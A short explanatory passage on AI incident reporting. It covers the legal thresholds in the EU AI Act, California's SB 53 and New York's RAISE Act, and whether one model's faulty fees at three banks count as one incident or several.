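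Legal duties to report cover only severe cases. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. It requires reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 covers events such as catastrophic harm and a loss of control that causes death or injury, and New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Wrong fees at three banks would probably not qualify under any of these laws.

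Even if all three banks reported their failures voluntarily, there is no settled way to count them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* treats it as unresolved whether harm from one model across many deployments is one incident or several. Recording a separate incident for each bank preserves the differences an analyst needs, provided the reports also record what the banks share.
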